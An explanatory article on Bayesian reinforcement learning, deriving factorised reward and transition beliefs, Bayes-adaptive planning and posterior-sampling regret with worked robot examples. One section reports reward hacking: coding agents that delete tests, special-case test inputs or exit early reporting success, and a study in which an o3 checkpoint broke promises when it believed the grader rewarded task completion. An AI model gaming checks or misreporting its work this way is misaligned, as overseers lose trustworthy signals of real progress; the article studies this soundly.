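# Bayesian reinforcement learning with separate beliefs about rewards and transitions

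## Unknown rewards, unknown transitions and Bayes' rule

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over what it does not know and revises it as observations come in. It can be unsure how the world responds to its actions and which outcomes are worth having. Research has mostly dealt with the first kind of uncertainty. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) attribute this to a common view among researchers that in many domains the dynamics are hard to model in advance, whereas the reward comes straight from knowledge of the domain. But Bayes' rule applies to both kinds of uncertainty, and under fairly mild conditions an agent can keep separate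 beliefs about rewards and transitions and update each on its own evidence.

### A robot and two rooms

A robot starts on the middle square of a three-square corridor, with room A at the left end and room B at the right. One of the rooms holds its goal, but the robot does not know which. The reward parameter θ is the room with the goal, either A or B. The robot's wheels also slip, so each attempt to move one square succeeds with probability η, the transition parameter, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The value of η is the same on every square and is also unknown to the robot. Entering the room with the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. A run ends when the robot enters either room, and the next run starts from the middle square with the goal in the same place.

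This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, here the five positions;
- a set of actions, here "left" and "right";
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,η), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward distribution p(r|s,a,s′,θ), which gives the chance of receiving reward r on that step;
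- a horizon, which limits the number of steps, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

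Suppose γ is 0.9 and η is 0.8. A robot that walks straight to the correct room then has an expected return of about 0.86, and one that walks straight to the wrong room gets 0. If η drops to 0.4, the first figure falls to about 0.68, but the best direction stays the same. So in this corridor η affects how much a run is worth, while θ alone determines which way to walk. A robot with even odds on the two rooms can expect only about 0.43 from its first run, even if it knows that η is 0.8. (In bigger problems the best policy usually depends on both, for instance when the more valuable room lies across the more slippery floor.)

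### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues lay it out, takes four steps. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before it has any data. It adopts a statistical model of how the data arise from that quantity. It observes some data. Then it computes the posterior, its distribution given those data, by Bayes' rule:

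posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given value of the unknown. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted constant only scales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The prior for θ can be as simple as one half for each room. The usual prior for η, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, is a Beta distribution. Beta(α,β) has a density proportional to η^(α−1) × (1−η)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every slip rate is equally plausible. A successful move has likelihood η, and multiplying the density by η raises α by one. A failed move has likelihood 1−η and raises β by one. The belief therefore stays a Beta distribution after every move, and the robot only has to count successes and failures.

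### Why the belief splits in two

The robot's data are a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of such a sequence as a product: one factor for the initial state, and then for each step a factor for the policy, one for the transition and one for the reward. With the unknown parameters written in, and hₜ standing for everything the agent has observed up to step t, the product over all steps t is

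p(data|θ,η) = p(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ|hₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ,η) × p(rₜ|sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁,θ)

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior. If the prior treats θ and η as independent, it is p(θ)p(η). The initial-state factor and the policy factors π(aₜ|hₜ) contain neither θ nor η. They have the same value for every candidate pair, so they vanish into the missing constant. What remains is

p(θ,η|data) ∝ p(θ)p(η) × ∏ P(s′|s,a,η) × ∏ p(r|s,a,s′,θ)

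Every factor on the right mentions θ or η, and none mentions both. Collecting them gives one group, p(θ) × ∏ p(r|s,a,s′,θ), and another, p(η) × ∏ P(s′|s,a,η). The constant that normalises the whole expression is a sum over θ and an integral over η of a product of the two groups, which equals the sum of one group times the integral of the other. Each group can therefore be normalised on its own, and

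p(θ,η|data) = p(θ|data) × p(η|data)

This posterior is factorised, so learning the exact value of η would not change the belief about θ, or vice versa. The visited states still appear in the reward group, as the places where the robot received its rewards. Bad wheels can keep a robot out of both rooms and so deprive it of evidence about the goal, but they don't affect how it should interpret any evidence it does get.

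Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) proved a version of this result in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which dates from 1999. They used a stronger assumption, called parameter independence, in which the prior is a product over all state-action pairs, with separate terms for transitions and rewards. They showed that the posterior keeps this form after each update, so an agent can learn an entire MDP as a collection of separate small problems. The corridor breaks their assumption because all its squares share one η, and because finding room A empty reveals that the goal is in room B. The split between θ and η still holds, since neither dependency links a transition parameter to a reward parameter. You and Kurniawati (2025) keep the same structure at a larger scale in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*. They assume an independent prior, treat the state-action term as a constant and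 obtain separate exact posteriors for the two sets of parameters, with neural networks supplying the features.

### One update by hand

Suppose the robot starts with a Beta(1,1) prior for η and a probability of one half for each room. It tries to move left, arrives on the square outside room A and receives a reward of 0.

The move succeeded, so the transition likelihood is η. The belief about η goes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1), and its mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The reward likelihood is the probability of receiving 0 on a corridor square, which is 1 whether the goal is in room A or room B. The belief about the goal therefore stays at one half for each room.

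The agent tries left again, enters room A and receives a reward of 1. The transition likelihood updates the belief about η to Beta(3,1), with mean 3/4. This time the reward likelihood is 1 under θ = A and 0 under θ = B, so the agent is now certain that the goal is in room A.

### Three conditions

The derivation rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

Keeping separate beliefs about rewards and transitions assumes that the two are independent in the prior. Suppose instead that a factory tends to send robots with worn wheels to buildings where the goal is in room A. A slip is then evidence about the goal, because the prior links wheel wear to the goal's location. Some methods use a joint belief from the start. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes one for continuous environments, in which the agent keeps weights over several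 learned models and multiplies each weight by the joint probability that the model assigns to the observed transition and reward. If those models pair particular dynamics with particular rewards, a transition can change the belief about reward.

*No observation has a likelihood that mixes θ and η.* The robot above always sees where it has ended up. Suppose instead that its position sensor fails while it stands outside room A, when the belief about η is still flat and the two rooms are equally likely to hold the goal. It pushes left once and observes only a reward of 0. If the goal is in room B, a reward of 0 was certain. If the goal is in room A, a reward of 0 means that the wheels slipped, which has probability 1−η, or one half on average under the flat belief. Bayes' rule therefore lowers the probability of room A from 1/2 to 1/3. It also makes the belief about η depend on where the goal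 is, which no pair of separate beliefs can represent. If the goal is in room A, η now follows Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3, and if it is in room B, the belief about η is still flat, with mean 1/2.

The same problem can arise when learning from someone else's actions. A person who turns away from room A may not want what is in it, or may think the floor there is too slippery. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) infers a demonstrator's rewards from observed states and actions. The transition terms cancel out of its posterior because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but the simplest version of its problem assumes known dynamics. The model of the demonstrator's policy depends on both the rewards and the dynamics, so if the dynamics were unknown, the demonstrator's choices would be evidence about both.

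*The agent chooses its actions from the observed history alone.* This assumption allowed the policy factor to drop out. The policy may be random, and it may depend on the agent's current belief or even treat that belief as part of the state, since the belief is computed from the history. It may not use private knowledge of θ or η. If a remote operator who knows where the goal is steers the robot, even the first push to the left is evidence about the goal's location, so the factor for that action belongs in the likelihood.

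Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what goes wrong when an agent confuses these two situations. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and a model is built from the behaviour of an expert who knows which is which. The box the expert chooses always contains the prize. When the agent uses this model to make its own choice, it picks a box at random, conditions on that pick as though the expert had made it, and concludes that the prize must be in that box. The correct probability is still one half. The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention by deleting the term for the probability of the action given θ, so that the agent learns only from the action's effects.

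### A test for evidence about reward

When the three conditions hold, an observation changes the reward part of a factorised belief only if its likelihood varies with θ. If the likelihood is the same for every value of θ that the agent still considers possible, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by a common factor, and normalisation cancels it.

The table applies the test to several observations, starting from even odds each time. It leaves out the transition factor, which is the same in both columns.

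| Observation | Likelihood if the goal is in A | Likelihood if the goal is in B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays in the corridor, reward 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Robot enters A, reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot enters A, reward 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot enters A, reward 1, sensor wrong one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot enters A, reward 1, sensor stuck at 1 in that room | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

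Receiving a reward is not enough to learn about θ. A reward of 0 in the corridor carries no information about θ, while a 0 in room A is as informative as a 1. With the unreliable sensor, a second reading of 1 on a later run, with an independent error, would raise the probability of room A from 0.9 to about 0.99. If the robot knows that the sensor is stuck, repeated readings of 1 would not change this probability.

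### The reward received and the reward intended

The stuck sensor separates two things that are usually both called "reward": the signal that reaches the agent, and the true reward, which the designer wants it to pursue. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) builds this distinction into the MDP. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns it into the observed reward. Where nothing is wrong, the two rewards are equal. In the paper's example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the function returns the maximum whatever the true reward is. The paper also cites an agent that was trained on a boat-racing game and scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, though it lost every race.

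Today's coding agents face the same gap. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines training environments in which an agent receives a description of a bug and is rewarded if its fix passes hidden tests. The goal is a correct fix, which passing the tests only approximates. Known ways to earn the reward without fixing the bug include deleting tests, writing code that handles only the test inputs, and making the program exit early and report success.

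A trained model may also come to act on its beliefs about what the reward signal favors, even when its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave the model a task it could complete only by breaking a promise. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

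Anyone building a Bayesian agent must therefore specify what θ stands for. If θ describes the signal, every informative reading teaches the agent how to get more of the signal. If θ describes the true reward, the agent needs a likelihood that connects the signal to it, and can learn only as much as that connection allows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the second view. They model the designer's true reward as a random variable unknown to the agent, which optimises a proxy reward, and they assume that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. The likelihood of the proxy then depends on the true reward but not on the dynamics, which satisfies the condition on mixed likelihoods. A reward function can therefore serve as evidence, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*,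 treat it as an observation about what the designer wants.

The cases below are ordered by the source of the evidence about reward: first rewards that the agent receives as it acts, then rewards that are missing from the record or carry a penalty to observe, and finally evidence from the designer.

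## Planning with the belief as part of the state

In the corridor, the robot never has to give up reward to learn, because it finds out where the goal is whichever room it enters first. In most problems, however, the agent may learn nothing from the action that looks best now, while an action that looks worse could improve its later choices. To compare them, the agent has to plan for how each action would change its beliefs.

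The standard approach makes the belief part of the state. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh trace this idea to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Later papers usually cite Duff's 2002 thesis, *Optimal learning*, for the formal model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). The thesis is about how to compute solutions to this model.

### The hyper-state

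A hyper-state is a pair (s,b), where s is the physical state and b is the agent's current belief about the unknown parameters. When the agent takes action a, it predicts the next state s′ and the reward r by averaging over everything it still considers possible. If the belief is factorised, the average splits into two parts:

P(s′,r|s,b,a) = P_b(s′|s,a) × p_b(r|s,a,s′)

The subscript b marks an average over the belief. Once the agent has seen s′ and r, Bayes' rule determines the new belief b′, so the next hyper-state is uncertain only because s′ and r are.

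This turns learning into planning. The agent does not know the transition probabilities of the MDP it is in, but it does know those of the BAMDP, since they follow from its prior. The usual recursive equation for the best achievable return, the Bellman equation, then applies:

V(s,b) = maxₐ Σ P_b(s′|s,a) × p_b(r|s,a,s′) × [r + γV(s′,b′)]

The sum runs over all next states and rewards. V(s′,b′) accounts for the value of information, because an outcome that teaches the agent something useful leads to a hyper-state from which it can collect more reward. A policy that picks the maximising action in every hyper-state is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return under the prior. It will usually collect less reward than the best policy for the true MDP, because the agent spends some of its steps learning which MDP it is in.

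### The value of one trial

In this example, the robot starts every run in a hall and makes one choice, between a charger and a ramp. The charger always gives a reward of 0.3. The ramp takes the robot to a storeroom, to a side passage or back to the hall, with unknown probabilities. Of these, only the storeroom can give a reward. It holds a parcel worth 1 on an unknown fraction θ of visits. Rewards are not discounted.

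The robot uses a Dirichlet distribution for the three destinations. This distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes and has one count per outcome. The expected probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total, and each observation adds one to the matching count. Suppose the prior is Dirichlet(2,1,1), with the storeroom first, so the expected probability of reaching the storeroom is 1/2. The robot keeps a separate Beta(1,1) belief about θ, with mean 1/2. One attempt at the ramp is then worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is less than the value of the charger.

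| Result of trying the ramp | Probability | New chance of reaching the storeroom | New chance of a parcel there | Ramp's expected reward next time | Best choice next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom, parcel | 1/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 0.4 | Ramp, 0.4 |
| Storeroom, no parcel | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 0.2 | Charger, 0.3 |
| Passage or hall | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 0.2 | Charger, 0.3 |

With two runs left, trying the ramp first has a value of 0.25 + (1/4 × 0.4) + (3/4 × 0.3) = 0.575. Using the charger twice gives 0.6, so the trial is not worth it. The trial gives up 0.05 in expected reward and raises the expected reward of each later run from 0.3 to 0.325, so two later runs would exactly make up for the loss. With ten runs left, a robot that tries the ramp once and then sticks with whichever option looks better has an expected total reward of 3.175, compared with 3.0 from using only the charger. The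 Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well, since it can keep experimenting.

The gain of 0.025 depends on both beliefs. If the robot knew that θ was 1/2, reaching the storeroom would raise the ramp's expected reward to 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.3, which only equals the charger's, so the robot would learn nothing useful from a single trial. If it knew instead that the ramp reached the storeroom half the time, finding a parcel would raise the ramp's value to 1/3, and the gain per later run would be about 0.008. So even when the two beliefs are independent, the value of learning about both can exceed the sum of the values of learning about each separately.

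### Two sets of counts

Dearden and colleagues built an agent that keeps separate beliefs about transitions and rewards. Each belief is a Dirichlet distribution, so the agent updates them after every step by adding one to a transition count and one to a reward count.

They used a shortcut based on the value of perfect information instead of solving the Bellman equation above, and described planning over belief states as the most challenging direction for future work. New information about an action is valuable only if it changes the agent's choice, either because an action that seemed inferior turns out to be the best, or because the apparent best turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The agent estimates how much it would gain on average from learning an action's true long-run value, adds this to the action's expected value, and picks the action with the highest total. To make these estimates,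 it draws complete MDPs from its two sets of beliefs, solves each one, and compares how much the solutions differ.

The value of perfect information is an upper bound on the value of the information from one trial. In the ramp example, learning the exact chance of getting a parcel per attempt would add about 0.06 to each later run, more than twice the 0.025 from an actual trial. The shortcut is also limited to one step of lookahead, so it can undervalue an action whose benefit comes from the further experiments it makes possible.

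Even so, keeping track of uncertainty helped. In an 18-state maze with a trap that carried a 10-point penalty, every Bayesian variant that used more than a few sampled models beat prioritized sweeping, a method that keeps a single best estimate of the MDP. The Bayesian agents stopped visiting the trap after a few tries because, although their beliefs about it were still uncertain, those beliefs implied it was probably bad.

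### Why most definitions take the reward as known

The 1999 agent learned both parts, but a BAMDP is usually defined with a belief about transitions only. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define the reward of a hyper-state as R(s,a), the known reward of its physical state, and extend the model to unknown rewards in a later section. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) also assume a known reward function in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*.

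Besides the view that designers already know the reward, the main reason for leaving rewards out of the belief is convenience. Ross and Pineau (2008), in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*, say that their method extends "trivially" to unknown rewards, but omit that case to keep the presentation simple. Arumugam and Singh cite ease of exposition in a footnote. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still define a BAMDP with a belief about the dynamics alone, though their exploration method also models uncertainty about rewards.

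Adding the reward parameters to the belief and updating them along with the rest is easy in principle, but it can make the planning problem larger and requires a choice of prior. If an action can lead to ten states and produce five different rewards, the planner may have to consider 50 outcomes instead of ten, each with its own new belief. A Beta distribution fits yes-or-no rewards, but for real-valued rewards with unknown noise, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that a uniform prior on the standard deviation can make the posterior collapse towards zero noise.

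Methods designed for known rewards may also base exploration on the wrong criteria. The Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the action's transition counts grow, but it has no term for uncertainty about the action's reward. In the ramp example, a planner that fixed θ at its average of 1/2 would assign a value of zero to a single trial.

A modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by moving the unknown reward into the transitions. Guez and colleagues did this in an infinite grid where each cell either held a reward or did not. Each row and column had a hidden parameter, and the probability that a cell held a reward was the product of its row and column parameters. The agent treated the contents of the cells as part of the unknown dynamics. This works only if the agent observes the reward, as it does here when it arrives at a cell, because otherwise the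 reward cannot be a visible part of the next state.

### Searching a tree of beliefs

Exact planning is infeasible in all but the smallest problems because each outcome produces a new belief. If each of the |S| physical states can lead to every other, the number of reachable hyper-states at horizon t is |S|^t, according to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. With ten states and a horizon of ten, there are ten billion reachable hyper-states.

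Some problems are easier than this count suggests, because an agent that has identified the true MDP can follow an ordinary optimal policy. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the most steps this identification can take under any policy, and show that planning can stop tracking beliefs after that point. Because the definition includes uninformative policies, the robot problem has an infinite information horizon: a robot that always chooses the charger never learns about the ramp.

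Guez and colleagues avoid enumerating the hyper-states by simulating only some of the possible futures. Their algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning or BAMCP, repeats the following steps before each real action:

1. Draw one complete transition model from the current posterior.
2. Simulate an episode in that model, starting from the current hyper-state. At each point in the search tree, choose the action with the largest Q + c√(log N/Nₐ), where Q is the action's average simulated return so far, N is the number of visits to that point, Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c sets how much to favour rarely tried actions.
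3. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new node and finish the episode with a simple default policy.
4. Update the average return of every action taken along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, but the simulations that reach each point in the tree together use the mix of models that Bayes' rule would give. In the ramp example, more simulated robots reach the storeroom under sampled models in which the ramp works well than under models in which it works badly. Among the simulations that have reached the storeroom once, the average chance of reaching it again is therefore 3/5, as the Dirichlet update gives. Guez and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations, the estimated values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, up to a chosen numerical precision. Drawing only the parts of a model that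 a simulation uses made their search 35 times faster in a 264-state maze.

In that maze, BAMCP collected an average reward of 965 over 20,000 steps, compared with 671 for SBOSS and 185 for BEB. SBOSS merges several sampled models into one optimistic model. On a nine-state problem, BAMCP scored only slightly higher than BEB, 387.6 to 386. In the infinite grid, the agent collected less reward when it was given the wrong prior, with the row and column parameters swapped.

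BAMCP was also tested on a problem where only the reward was uncertain. The agent chose repeatedly between a sure payment of 0.5 and a gamble that paid 1 with unknown probability. The Gittins index gives an exact solution to such one-state problems. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a Beta(17,19) belief about the gamble, the expected payment from gambling is only 0.47, but the index is 0.504, which exceeds the sure payment, so the Bayes-optimal agent gambles. The long-run value is 10.088 for gambling and 10.084 for taking the sure payment, and BAMCP needs a great many simulations to detect so small a difference.

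### EUBRL: one bonus from two uncertainties

*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) presents a method that takes less computation. The agent plans in the average MDP under its current belief and holds that belief fixed while it plans. The plan therefore leaves out the value of learning, and the algorithm has to add it back by changing the reward.

For each state and action, EUBRL computes two numbers. E_T measures how much the plausible transition models disagree about the next state, and E_R does the same for the reward. In the variance-based version, both are variances that shrink as data accumulate. The algorithm combines them into a total uncertainty E = k(√E_T + √E_R), where k is a scaling factor, and divides E by its maximum to get a weight w between 0 and 1. The planner then uses

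(1−w) × estimated reward + w × E

Suppose the maximum uncertainty is 1 and the estimated reward is 0.5. At an uncertainty of 0.8, the planner uses a reward of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, most of which is the incentive to explore. At an uncertainty of 0.1, it uses 0.46, which is close to the estimate. Older methods add a bonus to the estimated reward, while EUBRL also gives the estimate less weight when it is unreliable.

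Ma and Lee also separate learning about rewards from learning about transitions more fully than Dearden and colleagues did. In the 1999 model, the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state. When the robot slips from the ramp into the side passage, it records a reward of 0 for "ramp", which lowers the estimated reward for that action. In EUBRL, the reward also depends on the next state, so a slip changes the belief about where the ramp leads but not the belief about the storeroom's reward.

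The algorithm no longer separates uncertainty about rewards from uncertainty about transitions once it adds the two terms together. It gives a bonus for uncertainty about where an action leads even if resolving that uncertainty would not change what the agent does next, whereas the Bellman equation assigns value to information only if it can improve a later choice.

In return, EUBRL comes with strong guarantees. The regret in its main theorem is the gap between the value of the optimal policy and that of the agent's current policy, added up over T steps. With S states and A actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is with high probability at most of order

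√(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1−γ)²

For large T, the first term dominates and matches the known lower bound for any algorithm, up to logarithmic factors. A related bound limits the number of steps on which the agent is noticeably worse than optimal. Both bounds extend to a Bayesian agent with Dirichlet beliefs about transitions and normal beliefs about mean rewards, if the reward noise level is known. In their experiments, Ma and Lee let the agent learn the noise level too, and they prove that a key step of the argument can then fail in some MDPs. They also construct a case with two actions in which a confident but wrong prior is likely to keep the agent on the worse action forever.

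On Chain, a standard test with five states and unreliable actions, EUBRL earned an average of 3,473 over 1,000 steps. An older method with a variance-based bonus earned 3,465, BEB 3,430 and the average MDP with no bonus 3,078. The first two results are too close to rank, since EUBRL's standard error was 16. On Loop, where the agent must complete a long sequence of correct moves to find the better reward, EUBRL scored 395 and the average MDP 233. EUBRL's advantage over the other exploration methods was clearer in larger problems. In the noisy version of DeepSea, a grid with its main reward in a far corner, a variant of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run at every size tested.

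### Language models: known transitions, uncertain reward

Step-by-step reasoning in a language model reverses the usual convention, because the transitions are known but which answer will earn the reward is not. The state is the text so far, the action is the next stretch of text, and the transition appends the action to the state. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a BAMDP and train models on mathematics problems with a method they call BARL.

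For each training problem, BARL samples five attempts from the model and collects their final answers, along with the correct one. Each answer defines a hypothesis: an MDP in which that answer is right. After each step of reasoning, the method weights a hypothesis by

(model's current probability of giving that answer) × ∏ exp(−β|observed reward − predicted reward|)

The observed reward for a step is the change in the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and β sets how heavily a mismatch between predicted and observed rewards counts. The training signal for each step is the step's value averaged over the weighted hypotheses. If an answer that the model favours predicts the rewards badly, it loses weight, which encourages the model to try another approach.

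The second factor works as a reward likelihood, but the first is harder to justify as Bayesian evidence. The model generated the text itself, and appending it has the same result whichever answer is right, so in a strict BAMDP the text could not change the belief about reward. It still changes the model's answer probabilities, because the model computes by writing out steps. BARL therefore mixes external evidence with the results of the model's own computation.

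Zhang and colleagues use a question with four equally likely answers to illustrate the benefit of adapting to feedback. A policy that ignores feedback finds the right answer a quarter of the time, while one that receives a reward after each attempt can eliminate wrong answers until it succeeds. But on a real test question, the trained model receives no reward between attempts, so it has to rely on behavior it learned when rewards were available.

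BARL improved accuracy modestly. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.3% with BARL and 58.4% with GRPO, a standard method that rewards correct final answers. The scores were 65.1% and 63.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 59.3% and 58.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model also needed up to 50% fewer tokens with BARL than with GRPO. A third method, which used the same step-by-step rewards without the competing hypotheses, came within 0.6 or 0.7 points of BARL on all three models.

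## Posterior sampling, from independent to arbitrary priors

Bayes-adaptive planning takes a lot of computation because it has to account for how each possible observation would change the agent's beliefs. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) avoids that work. The agent draws one MDP at random from its posterior, acts for a whole episode as though that MDP were the true one, and then updates its beliefs. A single draw fixes both the rewards and the transitions, so the algorithm runs the same way whether or not the prior treats them as independent. But until 2026, the sharpest bounds on how much reward PSRL loses while it learns all relied on some form of independence.

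### One draw per episode

The idea of acting on a random draw from the posterior goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the method its current name and proved a performance guarantee for it. Every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, H, and the agent does the following:

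1. Draw one MDP from the posterior, given everything observed in earlier episodes.
2. Compute a policy that is optimal for this MDP.
3. Follow that policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the observed transitions and rewards.

In step 1, the agent can draw θ and η separately if the posterior is factorised, but otherwise it must draw them as a pair.

The choice between the charger and the ramp shows how PSRL explores. The charger gives a reward of 0.3 and the ramp gives 0.25 on average under the prior, so a robot that only compared averages would never try the ramp. A PSRL robot samples a probability of reaching the storeroom and a probability of finding a parcel there, and takes the ramp if their product exceeds 0.3. With the priors from that example, this happens 34% of the time. If the robot tries the ramp and finds a parcel, its chance of taking the ramp on the next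 run rises to 65%. After any other result from the ramp, that chance falls to 24%.

These percentages do not depend on how many runs remain. With two runs left, trying the ramp is not worthwhile, but the robot still tries it about a third of the time. With ten runs left, trying it is worthwhile, but the robot will probably skip it on the first run. Osband and colleagues accordingly describe PSRL as neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

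PSRL also never gives up reward solely to gain information. Suppose the robot had 100 rooms to choose from and a button that lit a lamp over the goal, with a reward of -0.01 for pressing it. Each sampled MDP already specifies where the goal is, so its optimal policy never presses the button. The robot would try one room after another and need about 50 runs on average to find the goal.

*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of weakness by separating whether the agent explores from how it explores. This variant of posterior sampling checks whether the sampled MDP's optimal policy is also optimal in the MDP estimated from the data. If it is, the agent follows the best policy for the estimated MDP. If not, it follows a fixed exploration policy supplied by the designer. In any fixed MDP with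 a unique optimal policy, the reward this variant loses grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, but the size of this loss depends on how informative the designer's policy is.

### The posterior-sampling identity

Bayesian regret is the return that an agent loses to a policy that knows the true MDP, added up over the episodes and averaged over the prior. To bound it for PSRL, call the true MDP M\* and the MDP that the agent draws for episode k Mₖ. The posterior is the distribution of M\* given the history, and the agent draws Mₖ from the posterior. Given the history, M\* and Mₖ therefore have the same distribution. For any bounded function g of an MDP,

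E[g(M\*) | history] = E[g(Mₖ) | history]

The two MDPs can still differ in any given episode. If the robot considers both rooms equally likely, its sampled goal is in the wrong room half the time.

Let V(π,M) be the expected return of policy π over one episode in M, and let π\* and πₖ be the optimal policies for M\* and Mₖ. The regret in episode k is V(π\*,M\*) − V(πₖ,M\*). It is hard to bound directly, because the agent does not know π\* and may never have followed it. But the best achievable return in an MDP is a function of that MDP, so the identity makes V(π\*,M\*) and V(πₖ,Mₖ) equal on average. The expected regret is therefore

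E[V(πₖ,Mₖ) − V(πₖ,M\*)]

This expression involves only the policy that the agent follows. If that policy does worse in the true MDP than in the sampled one, the sampled MDP must be wrong about some state and action that the policy can reach, and the agent is collecting data there. In the corridor with η known to be 0.8, the policy for the first run has a value of 0.86 in the sampled MDP and 0.43 on average in the true one, so the expected regret is 0.43.

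The identity holds for every prior, but only if the true MDP is drawn from that prior and the agent samples exactly from its posterior. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* that it fails when the aim is a guarantee for the worst MDP in some class, because a fixed MDP and a random draw do not have the same distribution. Boone and colleagues report that nobody has found such a worst-case bound for unmodified PSRL. Osband and colleagues extend their result to any single MDP with positive prior probability, but a continuous prior, such as a Dirichlet distribution, gives each individual MDP probability zero.

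### Reward error and transition error

The gap between a policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one comes from errors about rewards and errors about transitions. To separate them, consider a single step. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Let rₖ, Pₖ and Vₖ be the mean rewards, transition probabilities and values in the sampled MDP, and r\* and P\* the true mean rewards and transition probabilities. Let W be the value of the same policy in the true MDP. Writing PV for the average of V over the next states that P predicts, the gap at one state is

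Vₖ − W = (rₖ − r\*) + PₖVₖ − P\*W

Adding and subtracting P\*Vₖ turns this into

Vₖ − W = (rₖ − r\*) + (Pₖ − P\*)Vₖ + P\*(Vₖ − W)

The final term is the same gap one step later, averaged over the true next states. Repeating the substitution until the end of the episode, where both values are zero, leaves two errors for each step:

- the reward error, rₖ(s,a) − r\*(s,a);
- the transition error, Σ [Pₖ(s′|s,a) − P\*(s′|s,a)] × Vₖ(s′), summed over the next states s′.

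The expected regret is the expected sum of these errors along the agent's path in the true MDP. The derivation uses no assumption about the prior, so it also holds when beliefs about rewards and transitions are linked. Like the 1999 model of Dearden and colleagues, it defines the mean reward for each state and action, so in the corridor some uncertainty about slipping would count as reward error.

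Transition errors can distort the agent's estimated return much more than reward errors, because the value of the next state multiplies them. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has 50 steps. If the mean reward of one action is 0.1 too high in the sampled MDP, the agent overestimates its return by 0.1 each time it takes that action. If the sampled probability of reaching a state worth 40 instead of a dead end worth 0 is 0.1 too high, the agent overestimates its return by 4.

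The reward and transition errors both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n visits to a state and action. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) derive a bound on the transition error that has an extra factor of H. The disadvantage is smaller over a whole episode, because an agent that has just entered a bad state has little left to lose in that episode and so cannot suffer large losses at every step. In the sharpest analysis so far, the total transition error exceeds the total reward error by a factor of √H. These are worst-case rates. If the agent already knows the transitions, for example, all of its regret comes from reward errors.

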